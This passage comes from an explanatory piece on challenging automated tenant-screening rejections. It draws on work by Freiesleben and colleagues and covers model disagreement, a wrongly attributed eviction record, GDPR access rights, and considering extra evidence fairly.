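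The disagreement among the models shows that her result depended partly on arbitrary choices, not that her rejection has a 30% chance of being wrong. If rejecting her is correct, the 30 models that would have accepted her are the mistaken ones. The disagreement is a good reason for a human to review the decision, but a weak reason to reverse it automatically.

False information is stronger evidence that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues mention Dana's problem, a public record that belongs to someone else with the same name. If she can prove that the eviction isn't hers, and the system would have accepted her without it, a decision-maker who trusts the system has to accept that the rejection was wrong. To make this argument, she needs to see the information the system used and test the system with the record removed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans may already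 have a right to both under the GDPR.

The last kind is relevant evidence that the system never considered. Dana's namesake can't deny her eviction, but she might show that she lost her job that year and has paid her rent on time ever since. The paper proves that a decision-maker who uses extra evidence perfectly will make no more mistakes on average than one who ignores it. Real owners use evidence imperfectly and may be swayed by whoever writes the most touching letter. The owner could reduce this risk by asking everyone with an eviction the same two questions: what happened, and how have you paid your rent since?
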